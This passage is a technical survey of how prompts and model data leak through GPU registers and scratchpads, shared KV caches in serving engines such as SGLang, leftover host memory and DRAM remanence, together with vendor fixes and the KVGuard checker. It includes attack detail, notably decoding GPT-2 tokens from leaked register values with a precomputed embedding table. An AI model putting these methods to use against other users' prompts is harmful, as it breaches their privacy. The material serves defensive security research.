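Hardware can also fail to clear registers between one kernel and the next. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) wrote kernels that read registers without first setting them, and found values from other programs' kernels on an M1 MacBook Air, an iPhone X, a Samsung Galaxy A52 with a Qualcomm GPU, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070. These kernels read the registers directly, whereas Di Pietro and colleagues had seen register contents only after the compiler spilled them into device memory.

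This attack takes more skill than LeftoverLocals because the attacker has to alter the compiled kernel. None of the vendors' compilers would produce a kernel that reads an unset register, even from source code that used an unset variable. Altering the kernel requires no special privileges.

The attacker's kernel must also run on the same processing core as the victim's, immediately after it, and no programming interface lets a user choose the core. The GPU's firmware does the scheduling, and vendors do not document it. Pustelnik and colleagues found by experiment that all the GPUs they tested assign work to cores in rotation, so an attacker who starts enough threads to occupy every core will probably follow the victim on at least some of them.

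The attacker also needs to recover the values in a usable order. The firmware assigns physical registers to each kernel, and the method varies by vendor. On the Qualcomm GPU, a value the victim left in a register appeared in the register of the same name in the attacker's kernel, so the attacker could pick out the values they wanted. On Apple's GPUs, the researchers saw no pattern, and two neighbouring registers in one kernel were rarely neighbours in the next. On all three vendors' GPUs, values from a group of 32 threads that ran together stayed in order, but the attacker could not tell how groups from different parts of the victim's work fitted together.

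NVIDIA's fault was narrower because a value leaked only if the victim's kernel had written it to device memory, and then only from half of each group of 32 threads. The outputs of neural network layers could still leak, because in the two machine-learning frameworks that the researchers examined, PyTorch and tinygrad, each layer ran as a separate kernel and could pass its output to the next layer only through device memory.

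To measure how fast data could leak, the researchers had one program write labelled data to registers and another collect it. The second program recovered this data at 413 megabits per second on Apple's hardware, 241 on NVIDIA's and 19 on Qualcomm's. It collected far more data in total, up to 82 gigabits per second on Apple's GPU, mostly because the GPU was also drawing the screen. An attacker would therefore have to find the victim's data among much more unrelated data.

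### Pictures and prompts from registers

Pustelnik and colleagues then attacked a small image classifier for 28-by-28-pixel pictures. They chose its first layer, which applies several filters to the picture. Each filter outputs a slightly altered 576-pixel copy of the picture, so anyone who obtains that copy can see roughly what the user submitted.

On the Qualcomm phone, the attacker recovered 256 consecutive pixels after a single run of the classifier. That is 44.4% of one filter's output, and parts of the picture were clearly visible. On the NVIDIA card, the attacker recovered strips of 16 pixels in an unknown order. The researchers could still work out the order because the output is 24 pixels wide and the GPU handles 32 pixels at a time. Each strip therefore starts one row down and eight columns across from the previous one, and the two share eight columns. Neighbouring rows look alike,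 so the researchers arranged the strips to make the shared columns match as closely as possible.

They also used register contents to reconstruct parts of what other applications were drawing on the screen, in greyscale, with an algorithm designed for jigsaw puzzles. On phones, this attack bypasses the user permission that an app normally needs to record the screen.

For language models, the researchers chose GPT-2, an open model from 2019, running on the NVIDIA card. LeftoverLocals exposes the last step of a language model, and this attack goes for the first. GPT-2 begins by replacing each token with a fixed list of 768 numbers from a table, called an embedding, and adding a second fixed list that encodes the token's position in the text. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, only so many results are possible:

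50,257 × 1,024 = 51,463,168

The attacker calculates all of these lists in advance from the published model, then searches them for the leaked numbers in runs of 16. If all 16 numbers occur in the same order in one of the lists, the attacker knows both the token and its place in the text. A list of 768 numbers contains 48 such runs, and one match is enough, so the method works even if most of the data is lost.

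The researchers report 100% accuracy, with no false or missing tokens, but they give no sample size. Identifying a token took 22.5 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, so an attacker would collect the data first and decode it later. Building the look-up table for the first 30 positions took eight minutes and 20 GB of memory. The attack recovers answers as well as prompts, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next.

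Pustelnik and colleagues argue that the method extends to far larger models, since all language models start with some kind of embedding. The argument is sound, but they tested only GPT-2. For many later models, including LLaMA, the search would be smaller, because these models encode position at a later stage and the attacker would need to check only one list per token in the vocabulary. However, the attacker could no longer tell from the leaked list where in the text the token belonged, and would have to work out the word order some other way.

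### Which vendors had which fault

The scratchpad and register faults affected different sets of vendors. Pustelnik and colleagues tested registers in GPUs from three vendors, and AMD's security bulletin *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* adds AMD to that list.

| Vendor | Scratchpad leak (LeftoverLocals) | Register leak (Whispering Pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Yes |
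| AMD | Yes | Yes, according to AMD |
| NVIDIA | Not found, and NVIDIA says its devices are unaffected | Yes |
| Imagination | On some GPUs | Outside the study |
| Arm | Not found, and Arm says its devices are unaffected | Outside the study |
| Intel | Not found | Outside the study |

NVIDIA's scratchpads did not leak, and Trail of Bits suggests this is because academics had already exposed leaks in NVIDIA's memory, including its scratchpads, and the company knew about the problem. But the registers on a 2018 NVIDIA card did leak. A vendor that has dealt with leaks in one kind of on-chip memory may not have dealt with them in others, so buyers who read "not affected" in a security notice may need to check which memory it covers.

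### How far the attacks reach

Both attacks require the attacker to run code on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it. Someone who rents the card the next day would find nothing useful in its scratchpads, even if the provider never cleared them, because other kernels would already have overwritten the data.

This rules out many cloud arrangements. Trail of Bits thinks large providers probably don't let customers share a GPU unless the hardware partitions it, but it could not confirm this from public documentation. Pustelnik and colleagues point out that Google's Kubernetes service can share one GPU among up to 48 tenants, and that Microsoft's Hyper-V lets virtual machines share one. These tenants may be programs belonging to a single customer, in which case a leak between them matters less. University servers and company workstations with several users are more clearly at risk.

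On phones, Trail of Bits could not get a listener to use the GPU while in the background. The attack worked only when the listener and the target app were side by side on the screen or when the user quickly switched from one to the other. On Apple's devices, a model may run on the Neural Engine, a separate AI processor, instead of the GPU. The same Apple image-recognition software used the GPU on an iPhone X and the Neural Engine on a MacBook Air.

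Web pages appear unable to read this leftover data. WebGPU, the interface that gives websites access to the GPU's computing functions, sets scratchpads to zero before use, and a test page read only zeros even on GPUs that leaked data to ordinary programs. Pustelnik and colleagues found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari likewise set registers to zero in WebGL, an older graphics interface. A bug in a browser's GPU compiler could undo this protection, which is why Trail of Bits wanted the leak fixed in the driver.

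Neither team recovered a private model. Both got the victim's full weights from a public source and used them to interpret what leaked. If a company kept its weights secret, LeftoverLocals would directly expose only fragments, a fraction of a percent of the model, with no indication of how to get the rest. The company's users would be safer too, because the attacker would have neither the output matrix nor the embedding table needed to turn numbers back into words. If the company had fine-tuned an open model, the published tables might be close enough to the private ones to yield readable text. The main loss would then be users' conversations, as it is for anyone who runs an open model unchanged.

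### Clearing inside the kernel

A developer who can't wait for the vendor's fix can add instructions at the end of each kernel that overwrite the scratchpad with zeros. GPUs usually switch between users only when a kernel ends, so the data is gone before anyone else's kernel starts.

An optimising compiler may remove the instructions that write zeros just before a kernel ends, because the program never reads those zeros and they can't affect its result. Programmers can mark the memory as "volatile", which tells the compiler to keep every read and write. Even then, they can't easily check that the compiled code still writes the zeros, because few tools exist for examining compiled GPU code and applications don't usually store that code in a file.

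Most developers also do not write the kernels they depend on. The code that uses the scratchpad is usually inside a matrix library that specialists have tuned for speed, and an outsider would struggle to find every place that needs clearing. A compiler that added the zeroing code automatically, as WebGPU compilers already do, would solve both problems but make the kernels somewhat slower.

Pustelnik and colleagues judge that clearing registers at the end of a kernel would work on Apple's and Qualcomm's GPUs but not on NVIDIA's. This is probably because the NVIDIA leak involves copies made on the way to device memory, which a kernel can't overwrite by zeroing its own registers. The simplest fix the researchers propose is for the firmware to clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new kernel. The vendor would have to make this change, because GPUs run only vendor-signed firmware. An operating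 system could instead inspect each compiled kernel and reject any that reads a register before setting it.

Wiping the scratchpad after a kernel finishes protects its data only if no other kernel can run before the wipe. When Trail of Bits ran its tests, Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already wiped the scratchpads of AMD GPUs after each compute kernel, but it used a separate kernel to do so. A listener kernel waiting in the queue could therefore run after the victim and before the wipe.

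### What the vendors have fixed

AMD's bulletin on LeftoverLocals, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. The mode is off by default, and an administrator has to switch it on. AMD warns that it will slow down machines on which several processes would otherwise share the GPU, and that the clearing itself has a smaller effect on performance. AMD also offers this mode as its fix for the register leak.

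The Linux version wipes scratchpads as well as registers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the driver does this by running a "cleaner shader" between processes (a shader is a GPU program, much like a kernel). When an administrator triggers the cleaner by hand, it finishes before the GPU accepts any new task, so a listener can't run before the memory is cleared, as it could with Mesa. An administrator can also leave this mode off and run the cleaner only at certain times, such as when a user logs out. This works for a computer with one user at a time, but doesn't protect two users who are active at the same time.

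The setting is easy to get wrong. In April 2025, AMD's engineers changed it from an on-off switch to one with three modes. Mode 0 turns isolation off, as does the default, labelled "auto". Mode 1 separates the processes and runs the cleaner. Mode 2, called "legacy", restores an earlier form of isolation and does not run the cleaner. Shanmugam (2025), an AMD engineer who reviewed the change on a public mailing list, expected legacy mode to run the cleaner too, until a colleague explained that it would not.

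AMD started releasing the mode in May 2024 and was still adding products in 2026:

| AMD product | Software that provides the clearing mode |
|---|---|
| Instinct MI300X | ROCm 6.2.4 (AMD's GPU computing software), and a host driver from May 2024 for virtual machines |
| Instinct MI210 | ROCm 6.3.1, and a host driver and firmware update from June 2025 for virtual machines |
| Radeon RX 7000 and 9000 | Linux package 25.10.1 (May 2025), Windows driver 25.6.1 (June 2025) |
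| Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 | Linux package 25.10.1 (May 2025), Windows driver with a target date of October 2025 |
| Ryzen 8000 with built-in graphics | Windows driver 26.1.1 (2026) |
| Instinct MI25, Radeon PRO V520, V620 and V710 | On request from AMD's engineers |

AMD's default is defensible for a gaming PC, where the owner would lose speed for little benefit. But a shared server still has the original leak even after its administrator installs every update, if they leave the settings unchanged. Some Linux users may also have waited a long time for the option. Red Hat's tracking entry, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (Keshri, 2023), was still marked "new" and named no corrected version in September 2025, although such entries can lag behind the actual fixes.

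Registers need clearing even when programs run in separate virtual machines. AMD (2026) disclosed in May 2026 that firmware on the Instinct MI210, MI300X and MI325X and the Radeon PRO V710 did not properly clean up "shared register resources" between virtual machines. An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could access another's shared register resources. AMD's wording could refer to registers that control the hardware rather than those that hold a program's data, so it is unclear whether model data was at risk. AMD rated the flaw's severity 4.6 out of 10 and had already released a corrected driver for the three Instinct cards in June 2025.

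Apple told Trail of Bits in January 2024 that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes for LeftoverLocals. The researchers found that the older iPad Air no longer leaked but the M2 MacBook Air still did. Sorensen listed the M2 as unpatched in his talk later that year.

Registers in Apple's older M1 chip were still leaking data in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-49269* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of security flaws, describes an app on an M1 computer that recovers a secret from registers another app has used, although the system is supposed to isolate the two. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer security response centre, reproduces the finder's account. In that account, the victim app generated a new random 128-bit number for each trial, and the attacking app recovered it exactly in all 20 trials on a MacBook Air running macOS 26.3.1. The attacking app did not find the number when it ran without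 the victim. Because the secret was planted, the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could pick out useful data on a busy machine. Pustelnik and colleagues had reported the register leak to Apple in July 2023, with the M1 among their test devices.

Apple disputed the entry, saying that the behaviour affects only legacy hardware and that its current chips prevent it. MITRE published the entry anyway and marked it as disputed. Apple may be right, but if the fix is in the hardware, owners of M1 computers can't get it from an update, so they need to be careful about which apps they run alongside a private model.

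Qualcomm released new firmware in January 2024 and said more patches would follow. According to SC Media, the firmware covered the Adreno 630 family of GPUs, including those in phones with the Snapdragon 845, but the older Snapdragon 835 might remain vulnerable. Phone owners depend on the manufacturer to pass on these patches, and many manufacturers have stopped updating phones of that age. Imagination included its fix in the software it gave device makers in December 2023. Google added protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs to ChromeOS in January 2024.

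NVIDIA and Qualcomm both reproduced the register leak and told Pustelnik and colleagues that they were working on fixes. The researchers could not give version numbers for the fixes at the time, so the owner of an RTX 2070 would need to repeat the experiment to be sure that a later driver had stopped the leak.

Outsiders still lack a standard way to make such checks. Trail of Bits complained in 2024 that no portable test suite existed for simple GPU memory leaks. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) presents test programs for evaluating tools that detect GPU memory errors. The programs include reads of uninitialized device memory, but their developers could not establish a reliable correct answer for reads of an uninitialized scratchpad.

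## Prompts left behind inside model-serving software

A GPU driver that clears memory between processes doesn't protect the customers of a shared language model from each other, because the service typically handles all their requests in one long-lived process.

A program called a serving engine manages this process. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how three widely used engines, vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, manage the KV cache. For each request, the engine takes free pages from the common pool and records in a table which page holds which part of the text. GPU kernels use this table to find the keys and values they need. When the request ends, the engine returns the pages to the pool, usually without erasing them.

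In normal operation, customers never receive this leftover data, because each request writes to a position in the cache before reading from it. But if the engine gets a length or a page number wrong, one customer's request can read another's data, and neither the driver nor the hardware will stop it.

### The leak at Cloudflare

The leak in Cloudflare's Workers AI service between 27 August and 9 September 2026 came from an error of this kind. Cloudflare ran the model GLM-5.3 on SGLang, an open-source engine, and split the work between two groups of GPUs. SGLang's *PD Disaggregation* explains that the work has two phases with different demands. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache, which takes a lot of computation. In the second phase, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory. Running both phases on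 the same machines is inefficient, so large services often use separate machines for each. The prefill machines then send the finished cache to the decode machines over the network.

Cloudflare had set the model to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill GPUs had room for only 681,280, according to KIberblick. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch. It assumed that SGLang would answer any prompt that was too long with an error message. Instead, a prompt that fell in the gap led to the following:

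1. The decode machine reserved enough pages for the full prompt.
2. SGLang on the prefill machine rejected the prompt as too long and replaced it internally with a placeholder of one token.
3. The rejected request should have ended there, but with prefill and decode separated it carried on. The prefill machine processed the placeholder and wrote one page.
4. The decode machine read all the pages it had reserved. Apart from the one new page, they still held keys and values from other customers' earlier requests.
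5. The model wrote a fluent answer based on this data, and the customer received it with no sign of an error.

At the common page size of 16 tokens, a 700,000-token prompt would need 43,750 pages. The prefill machine would have written one of them and left the rest unchanged.

The model could turn these leftovers into words because attention, the step that reads the cache, does not depend on who wrote the data. For each new token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and compares it with the key *k* at every position in the cache. In the standard form of attention, where *d* is the count of numbers in a key:

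weight of position i = exp(q · k(i) / √d) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all positions)

output = weight(1) × v(1) + weight(2) × v(2) + …

A stranger's keys and values enter these sums in the same way as the customer's own would. If Cloudflare's engine had zeroed each page before reusing it, every leftover *v* would have been 0 and added nothing to the output. The customer would have received a useless answer, but it would not have contained other people's text.

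According to KIberblick, all 155 affected answers were to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, or about 2.7 million characters of English. Few customers send prompts that long. Cloudflare found that the requests resembled ordinary work with long documents and saw no sign that anyone had exploited the fault. Someone who knew about it could have triggered it with any text of the right length. They would have had little control over what came back, because SGLang discarded their prompt and they could not choose whose pages the decode machine reserved.

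### Discovery and repair

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. The report came on 8 September, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, and Cloudflare fixed its service the next day. Cloudflare's tests had missed the problem because they checked only the speed of answers and whether the status codes marked requests as successful, and every faulty answer came with a success code. KIberblick notes that Cloudflare's public report does not mention whether the company informed the affected customers.

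Another SGLang user had reported the same bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the leak began. That user described it as rejected requests producing garbage, and nobody treated it as a data leak. The mistake is understandable, because the leftover pages on a test machine might hold only the tester's own earlier prompts, or a jumble of several, and the output would look like nonsense. Still, when an engine produces text unrelated to the prompt, its developers need to find out where the text came from before dismissing it as a quality problem.

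The SGLang team also described a related class of faults, which it calls "distributed use-after-free". A use-after-free happens when a program releases memory but keeps using the old address, even though the memory may now belong to something else. Splitting the work between machines makes this mistake easier to make, because one machine can release the memory while another still has the address.

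According to NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, its software for running such split services, each decode machine gives the prefill machines the location of its GPU memory during set-up. The prefill machines can then write there by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network hardware places data directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

If customer A cancels a request while a prefill machine is still sending the request's cache, the decode machine might release A's pages and assign them to customer B. Any of A's data that arrives after that lands in B's cache, and B's answer may draw on A's prompt. To prevent this, the decode machine has to keep the pages out of the pool until the transfer has definitely ended. Zeroing the pages when A cancels does not help, because A's data arrives after the wipe. llm-d's guide for operators, *Disaggregated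 Serving*, lists freeing the caches of cancelled requests among the complications of splitting prefill and decode.

According to KIberblick, these late writes could occur in SGLang's standard configurations since version 0.4, released in early 2025. It reports no case of a customer receiving someone else's text this way. Late writes would be hard to notice because they occur only when a cancellation comes at the wrong moment, whereas the over-long prompts at Cloudflare failed every time.

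The fixes are necessary only for installations that separate prefill from decode and transfer the cache with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI, three software packages for moving data between machines. SGLang 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL users by default, and 0.5.22, released on 19 October, also protects MORI users by default. Cloudflare recommends 0.5.22 or later. The SGLang team left a few fixes for 0.5.23 and did not add any to older version lines, so operators on those lines have to upgrade.

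Upgrading does not remove the mismatch between context limit and cache size that started the leak at Cloudflare. SGLang prints the size of its cache when it starts, and KIberblick advises operators to lower the context limit if it exceeds that size. They should check again after any change to the weights, the number format or the way the model is split over GPUs, because each affects how much memory is left for the cache. This is a practical concern at Cloudflare, which said in August that it compresses both the weights and the KV cache to fit its largest models into memory.

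SGLang can also have the decode machine compare a checksum, a short number computed from the data, with one from the prefill machine. This check is off by default because it slows the server, and it does not yet work with every type of model.

SGLang has since changed how it handles settings it cannot follow. *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), published on 4 December by LMSYS, the organisation behind the engine, explains that earlier versions adjusted or ignored some of these settings and kept running with a warning. In the cases addressed so far, version 1.0 refuses to start or rejects the request with an error, and the developers will treat any remaining silent change as a bug. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so other operators have probably made assumptions like Cloudflare's. The developers acknowledge in the announcement that they prioritised fast development over stable interfaces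 for most of the project's life.

### A catalogue of cache faults

The bug at Cloudflare was one of many. Cheong and colleagues went through the repair histories of vLLM and SGLang and collected 29 past bugs in the handling of the KV cache, seven in vLLM and 22 in SGLang. Sorted by type, with one bug counted twice because it combines two faults, they are:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Past bugs |
|---|---|---|
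| Wrong or outdated mapping | The table points to the wrong page for a request | 9 |
| Uninitialised read | A request reads a position that nothing has written since the page was last assigned | 9 |
| Use-after-free | The engine reuses a page that something else still needs | 5 |
| Permission violation | A request writes to a shared page or to another request's page | 3 |
| Out-of-bounds access | The engine goes past the end of a request's table or pages | 3 |
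| Double free | The engine releases the same page twice | 1 |

Uninitialised reads are the type of bug that exposed data at Cloudflare. In one vLLM example, the engine had moved the pages of an earlier prompt to the host's memory and needed to bring them back for a new request that began with the same text. It brought back only the more recent page but marked both as ready. The new request then read whatever had previously been stored in the older page's memory. Because the engine shares pages between requests that begin alike, it could later have passed the wrong data to other requests.

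In an SGLang example of a use-after-free, the engine kept the page for a common prompt opening so later requests could reuse it, but mistakenly released it when the first request ended. Another request received the page and overwrote it. Anyone whose prompt began with that opening would then have received an answer based partly on the other request.

Programmers normally look for such errors with a memory checker. A common one, AddressSanitizer, detects stray accesses by surrounding each allocation with forbidden zones and keeping released memory out of use for a while. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer makes similar checks on GPUs. Both work at the level of whole allocations, and the entire KV cache is one allocation. If a request reads the wrong page, the address is still inside that allocation, so the checker reports no error. Compute Sanitizer also misses uninitialised reads by later customers,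 because it treats a page as initialised once any customer has written to it.

KVGuard, the checker that Cheong and colleagues built, keeps a small record for each page. The record lists which requests may read or write the page and marks which positions the current owner has filled. When the engine assigns the page to a new request, KVGuard removes the marks, so old data counts as unwritten even though it is physically still there. The checker then tests the engine's work at five points:

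- when the engine assigns, shares or releases a page
- when it builds a request's table of pages in the host's memory
- when it copies that table to the GPU
- when a kernel looks up an entry in the table
- when a kernel reads or writes the page itself

Of the 37 old and new bugs the team studied, 23 showed up only at the last three checks, so a tool that monitored only the assignment and release of pages would have missed them.

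KVGuard also covers transfers between machines. A transfer that delivers too little ends with the same signal as a complete one, so the receiving machine cannot tell them apart. KVGuard has the sender report how many positions it wrote, and marks only those as filled. At Cloudflare, the prefill machine would have reported one token, and KVGuard should have stopped the decode machine at the next position. This is a prediction from the design rather than a test result, because none of the catalogue's descriptions mentions an over-long prompt.

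For each of the 29 bugs, the researchers tested the KVGuard checker on the last version of the engine that contained the bug and the first version without it. KVGuard reported a fault in every faulty version and in none of the repaired ones. Many of the bugs had no visible effect, but one in vLLM let a request touch pages belonging to other requests 276 times in a run, and 30 of 64 answers differed from those of the repaired version. The researchers measured wrong accesses and changed answers, but did not test whether anyone could have read another user's words in those answers.

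KVGuard also found eight new bugs, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, and raised no false alarms. Two had no visible effect because the GPU code happened to ignore the bad data, and one only left a request waiting forever. In another, a prefill machine released the cache of a cancelled request while the decode machine was still copying from it. This is the same kind of bug as SGLang's late writes, but in the opposite direction. The researchers tested SGLang 0.5.22, the release Cloudflare recommends, which suggests that this release did not end the problem of cancelled transfers. They have submitted fixes for all eight bugs.

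How much KVGuard slows generation depends heavily on the model. On an H100, it increased the average time per output token by 3.0% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang for a model with 14 billion weights. For a model with 1 billion weights, the time rose to between 1.8 and 3.7 times normal, because the checks took about as long as the model's own work. Prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens raised it further, to 7.6 times normal in vLLM and 10.8 times in SGLang. KVGuard's records never took up more than 0.11% of the cache's size. Compute Sanitizer made the same small model 116 times slower in vLLM and 231 times slower in SGLang, even though it could not detect accesses to the wrong page.

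Cheong and colleagues intend KVGuard for testing before release, for investigating incidents, and perhaps for a small sample of machines in live service, so it can find a bug only if a test or a sampled request triggers it. An operator in Cloudflare's position, for example, would have had to send a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens during testing. KVGuard also doesn't cover some causes of mix-ups between customers. Engines use a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, to identify prompts with the same opening. If two different openings produce the same hash, the engine gives one customer the other's pages and records this as legitimate sharing, so all of KVGuard's checks pass.

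### Copies of the prompt in the host's memory

Before a prompt reaches the KV cache, it exists as plain text in the host's memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) measured how much of that text remains when people run models on their own computers. The researchers used llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama to run four open models with 4 to 14 billion weights. Each test prompt contained a new random identifier. The researchers confirmed that the identifier was not already in memory, sent the prompt, waited for the answer, and then searched a copy of the server's memory for the identifier.

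The researchers found 13 or 14 readable copies of every prompt they measured. They then had twelve users send prompts one after another to the same server process and searched its memory once at the end. They found text from 11 of the 12 users, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 MB. Because they ran only one sequence of twelve users, the true share of users whose text remains is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 98%. But the copies clearly remain long after the request that created them has ended.

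Ibrahim and colleagues used a debugger to trace where the copies came from. The server receives the prompt as a web request, extracts the text from its JSON (a common format for sending data), inserts it into the template that the model expects, and builds an internal request from the result. Each step makes at least one new copy. The program also leaves copies behind when a piece of text outgrows the memory reserved for it, because it copies the text to a larger area and releases the old one without erasing it. If the program doubles the area each time, a prompt that ends up in an area of 16,000 characters may leave its first 8,000 characters in one place, its first 4,000 in another, and so on.

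When a program releases memory, a part of the program called the allocator keeps that memory for the program's next request, because this is faster than returning it to the operating system and requesting it again. The operating system doesn't clear the memory because it never gets it back. The serving engine manages its pool of KV-cache pages in the same way.

The researchers assume an attacker whose program runs under the same user account as the server, such as a browser extension or an editor plug-in. Such a program may not be able to read the server's memory directly, because Ubuntu, the version of Linux they used, normally lets a program inspect only processes it started. The results therefore show what the memory contained, but not that any installed program could have read it.

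A bug in the server could expose leftover prompts to people on other computers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Bleeding Llama, a 2026 flaw in Ollama that made the program read past the end of a block of memory while converting a model file. Such a flaw can return whatever is stored next to the intended data, and it is more likely to return an old prompt if the process keeps many of them. Many of these supposedly local servers are also open to the internet; the researchers counted 32,723 publicly reachable Ollama servers on 4 July 2026.

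Running part of a model on a GPU did not keep prompts out of the host's memory. When the researchers ran one of the models this way, they found nine copies of their canaries in host memory after one request, and all nine were still there after ten idle seconds. They did not test a model running entirely on the GPU, but the result would probably be similar because the host has to receive and prepare the text wherever the model runs.

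### What the sanitising fix achieved

Ibrahim and colleagues then modified llama.cpp to clear some of this data. Their version zeroed KV-cache entries on release, wiped selected areas that held requests and answers, and handled certain sensitive objects with an allocator designed to protect them. They repeated the test with twelve users:

| | Original llama.cpp | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
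| Readable text | 10,834 KB | 3,352 KB |
| Users whose prompts were recoverable | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The fix removed 29% of the copies and 69% of the text, yet it did not fully protect a single additional user. An attacker needs only one copy of a prompt, and each exposed user had ten on average. If the fix had removed each copy with a probability of 29%, independently of the others, the chance of removing all ten would have been

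0.29^10 ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. Even a fix that removed 90% of copies would clear all ten only about a third of the time. In reality the copies are not independent, because the fix either covers a step in the program or misses it, and a step it misses leaves a copy for every user.

The researchers conclude that developers must follow the prompt through the whole program and clear it at each step. Alternatively, the allocator could overwrite memory whenever the program releases it, which a debugging option in the standard C library on Linux does. This should remove released copies of the prompt regardless of which step created them, including those left behind when strings grow, but not copies the program still holds.

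Clearing the KV cache took very little time. Over 50 requests per model, the average time to answer changed by between −0.016 and +0.019 seconds, less than 0.6% for all four models. One model was slightly faster with clearing, so differences this small are probably chance variation. These times cover only the zeroing of the KV cache, not the whole fix, which also wipes the host's memory. The researchers do not report the overhead of that step separately.

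This measurement also came from a workstation with an 8 GB GPU, not a busy data-centre server, where speed is the usual reason for leaving pages uncleared. A rough calculation suggests that clearing would add only a modest delay there too. At 512 KiB per token, the KV cache of a 1,000-token prompt takes up about 524 MB. An H100 writing zeros at its full memory speed of 3.35 TB per second would clear it in 0.16 milliseconds, while a model of that size takes about 4 milliseconds to produce one token. A real engine would need somewhat longer, because it also has to start the clearing and wait for it to finish before reusing the pages. An operator who handles confidential prompts would have good reason to measure the delay before ruling out clearing as too slow.

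### Copies on disk and after shutdown

Some model-serving software also saves prompts to files. Ibrahim and colleagues found that LM Studio, in the default configuration they tested, wrote prompts as plain text to a log file, where they were still readable days later. After the researchers turned off the "logSensitiveData" setting and restarted the program, new prompts no longer appeared in the files they examined. They found no prompts in Ollama's files.

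The llama.cpp server can also save a conversation's state, including its KV cache, to disk and reload it later. When an operator turns this feature on, a client needs a valid key to use it, but the server did not check whether the client loading a conversation was the one that had saved it. In 200 trials, a second client loaded the first client's conversation every time. The researchers then asked the model to continue the conversation, and the secret planted in it appeared in 126 of the 200 answers.

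Models differed widely in how often they printed the secret. Gemma and Qwen did so in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 and Phi-4 in one. Searching Phi-4's answers for a canary would have missed the leak 49 times out of 50. Answers alone therefore cannot show that customers' caches stay separate, and engine developers also have to check which pages each request reads, as KVGuard does.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no canaries in the memory they examined after shutting the server down, but this does not show that the text was gone. They had been searching memory that belonged to the server process, and the operating system takes that memory back when the process ends, so their search could no longer reach it. Linux clears a page before giving it to another program, so ordinary programs should not be able to read the old prompts. Until Linux clears a page, the text may still be in the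 memory chips, where an administrator or someone with physical access to the computer could find it.

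## Recovering a model after the power is cut

After a power cut, DRAM can keep its data for a fraction of a second to hours, depending on the chip and its temperature. In a cold boot attack, the attacker has to restore power before too much of the data is lost.

### How the charge fades

The capacitor in a DRAM cell has two conductors. One holds charge or not, depending on the bit, and the chip's maker permanently wires the other to either the power supply or ground. According to *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008), the study that made cold boot attacks widely known, a cell wired to ground fades to 0 as its charge leaks away, and a cell wired to the supply fades to 1. Cells of the same kind sit together, so one chip had alternating bands of memory that faded to 0 and to 1. Typically only about 0.05% of cells consistently faded to the opposite value from their neighbours.

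Memory cells leak charge at different rates, and *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports that they hold data without a refresh for anywhere from milliseconds to many hours. The standard refresh interval is 64 milliseconds because it has to protect the fastest-leaking cells at the highest permitted temperature, though most cells could go much longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports a test of 24 chips at room temperature in which no errors appeared until the interval reached one second.

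Cooling slows the loss of charge because the leakage current through the silicon depends on electrons freed by heat. In 368 chips of LPDDR4, a type of DRAM common in phones, the number of cells that failed within a given time rose roughly tenfold for every 10 °C increase in temperature, according to *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022).

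### How long the data lasts

Halderman and colleagues filled the memory of six PCs, made between 1999 and 2007, with a known pattern, cut the power for a set time and counted the wrong bits. Completely faded memory gives an error rate of about 50%, because half the bits match the pattern by chance. At normal operating temperatures, the machine whose memory faded fastest reached that point in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took about 35. Data faded slowly at first and then faster, so most machines had few errors in the first few seconds.

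The researchers then chilled the memory of four machines to −50 °C with an upturned can of air duster. After a minute without power, at least 99.9% of the bits were still correct. They kept a module from the oldest machine in liquid nitrogen for an hour, and 0.17% of its bits changed.

The data decays only while the memory is without power. When the machine restarts, the memory controller resumes refreshing the memory, and the attacker can take as long as needed to copy the contents. If the machine clears its memory at start-up, the attacker can move the chilled module to another computer that doesn't.

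Newer memory loses data faster than older memory at normal temperatures, but cooling still slows the loss. In *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017) tested five modules of DDR3 and two of DDR4, the generations of PC memory that followed those in the 2008 study. The modules lost a large share of their data within 3 seconds at normal temperatures, but at −25 °C they kept 90% to 99% of it during a 5-second move to another machine. The researchers expect the problem to last, because manufacturers can't shrink the capacitors much further without making the memory unreliable or refreshing it far more often.

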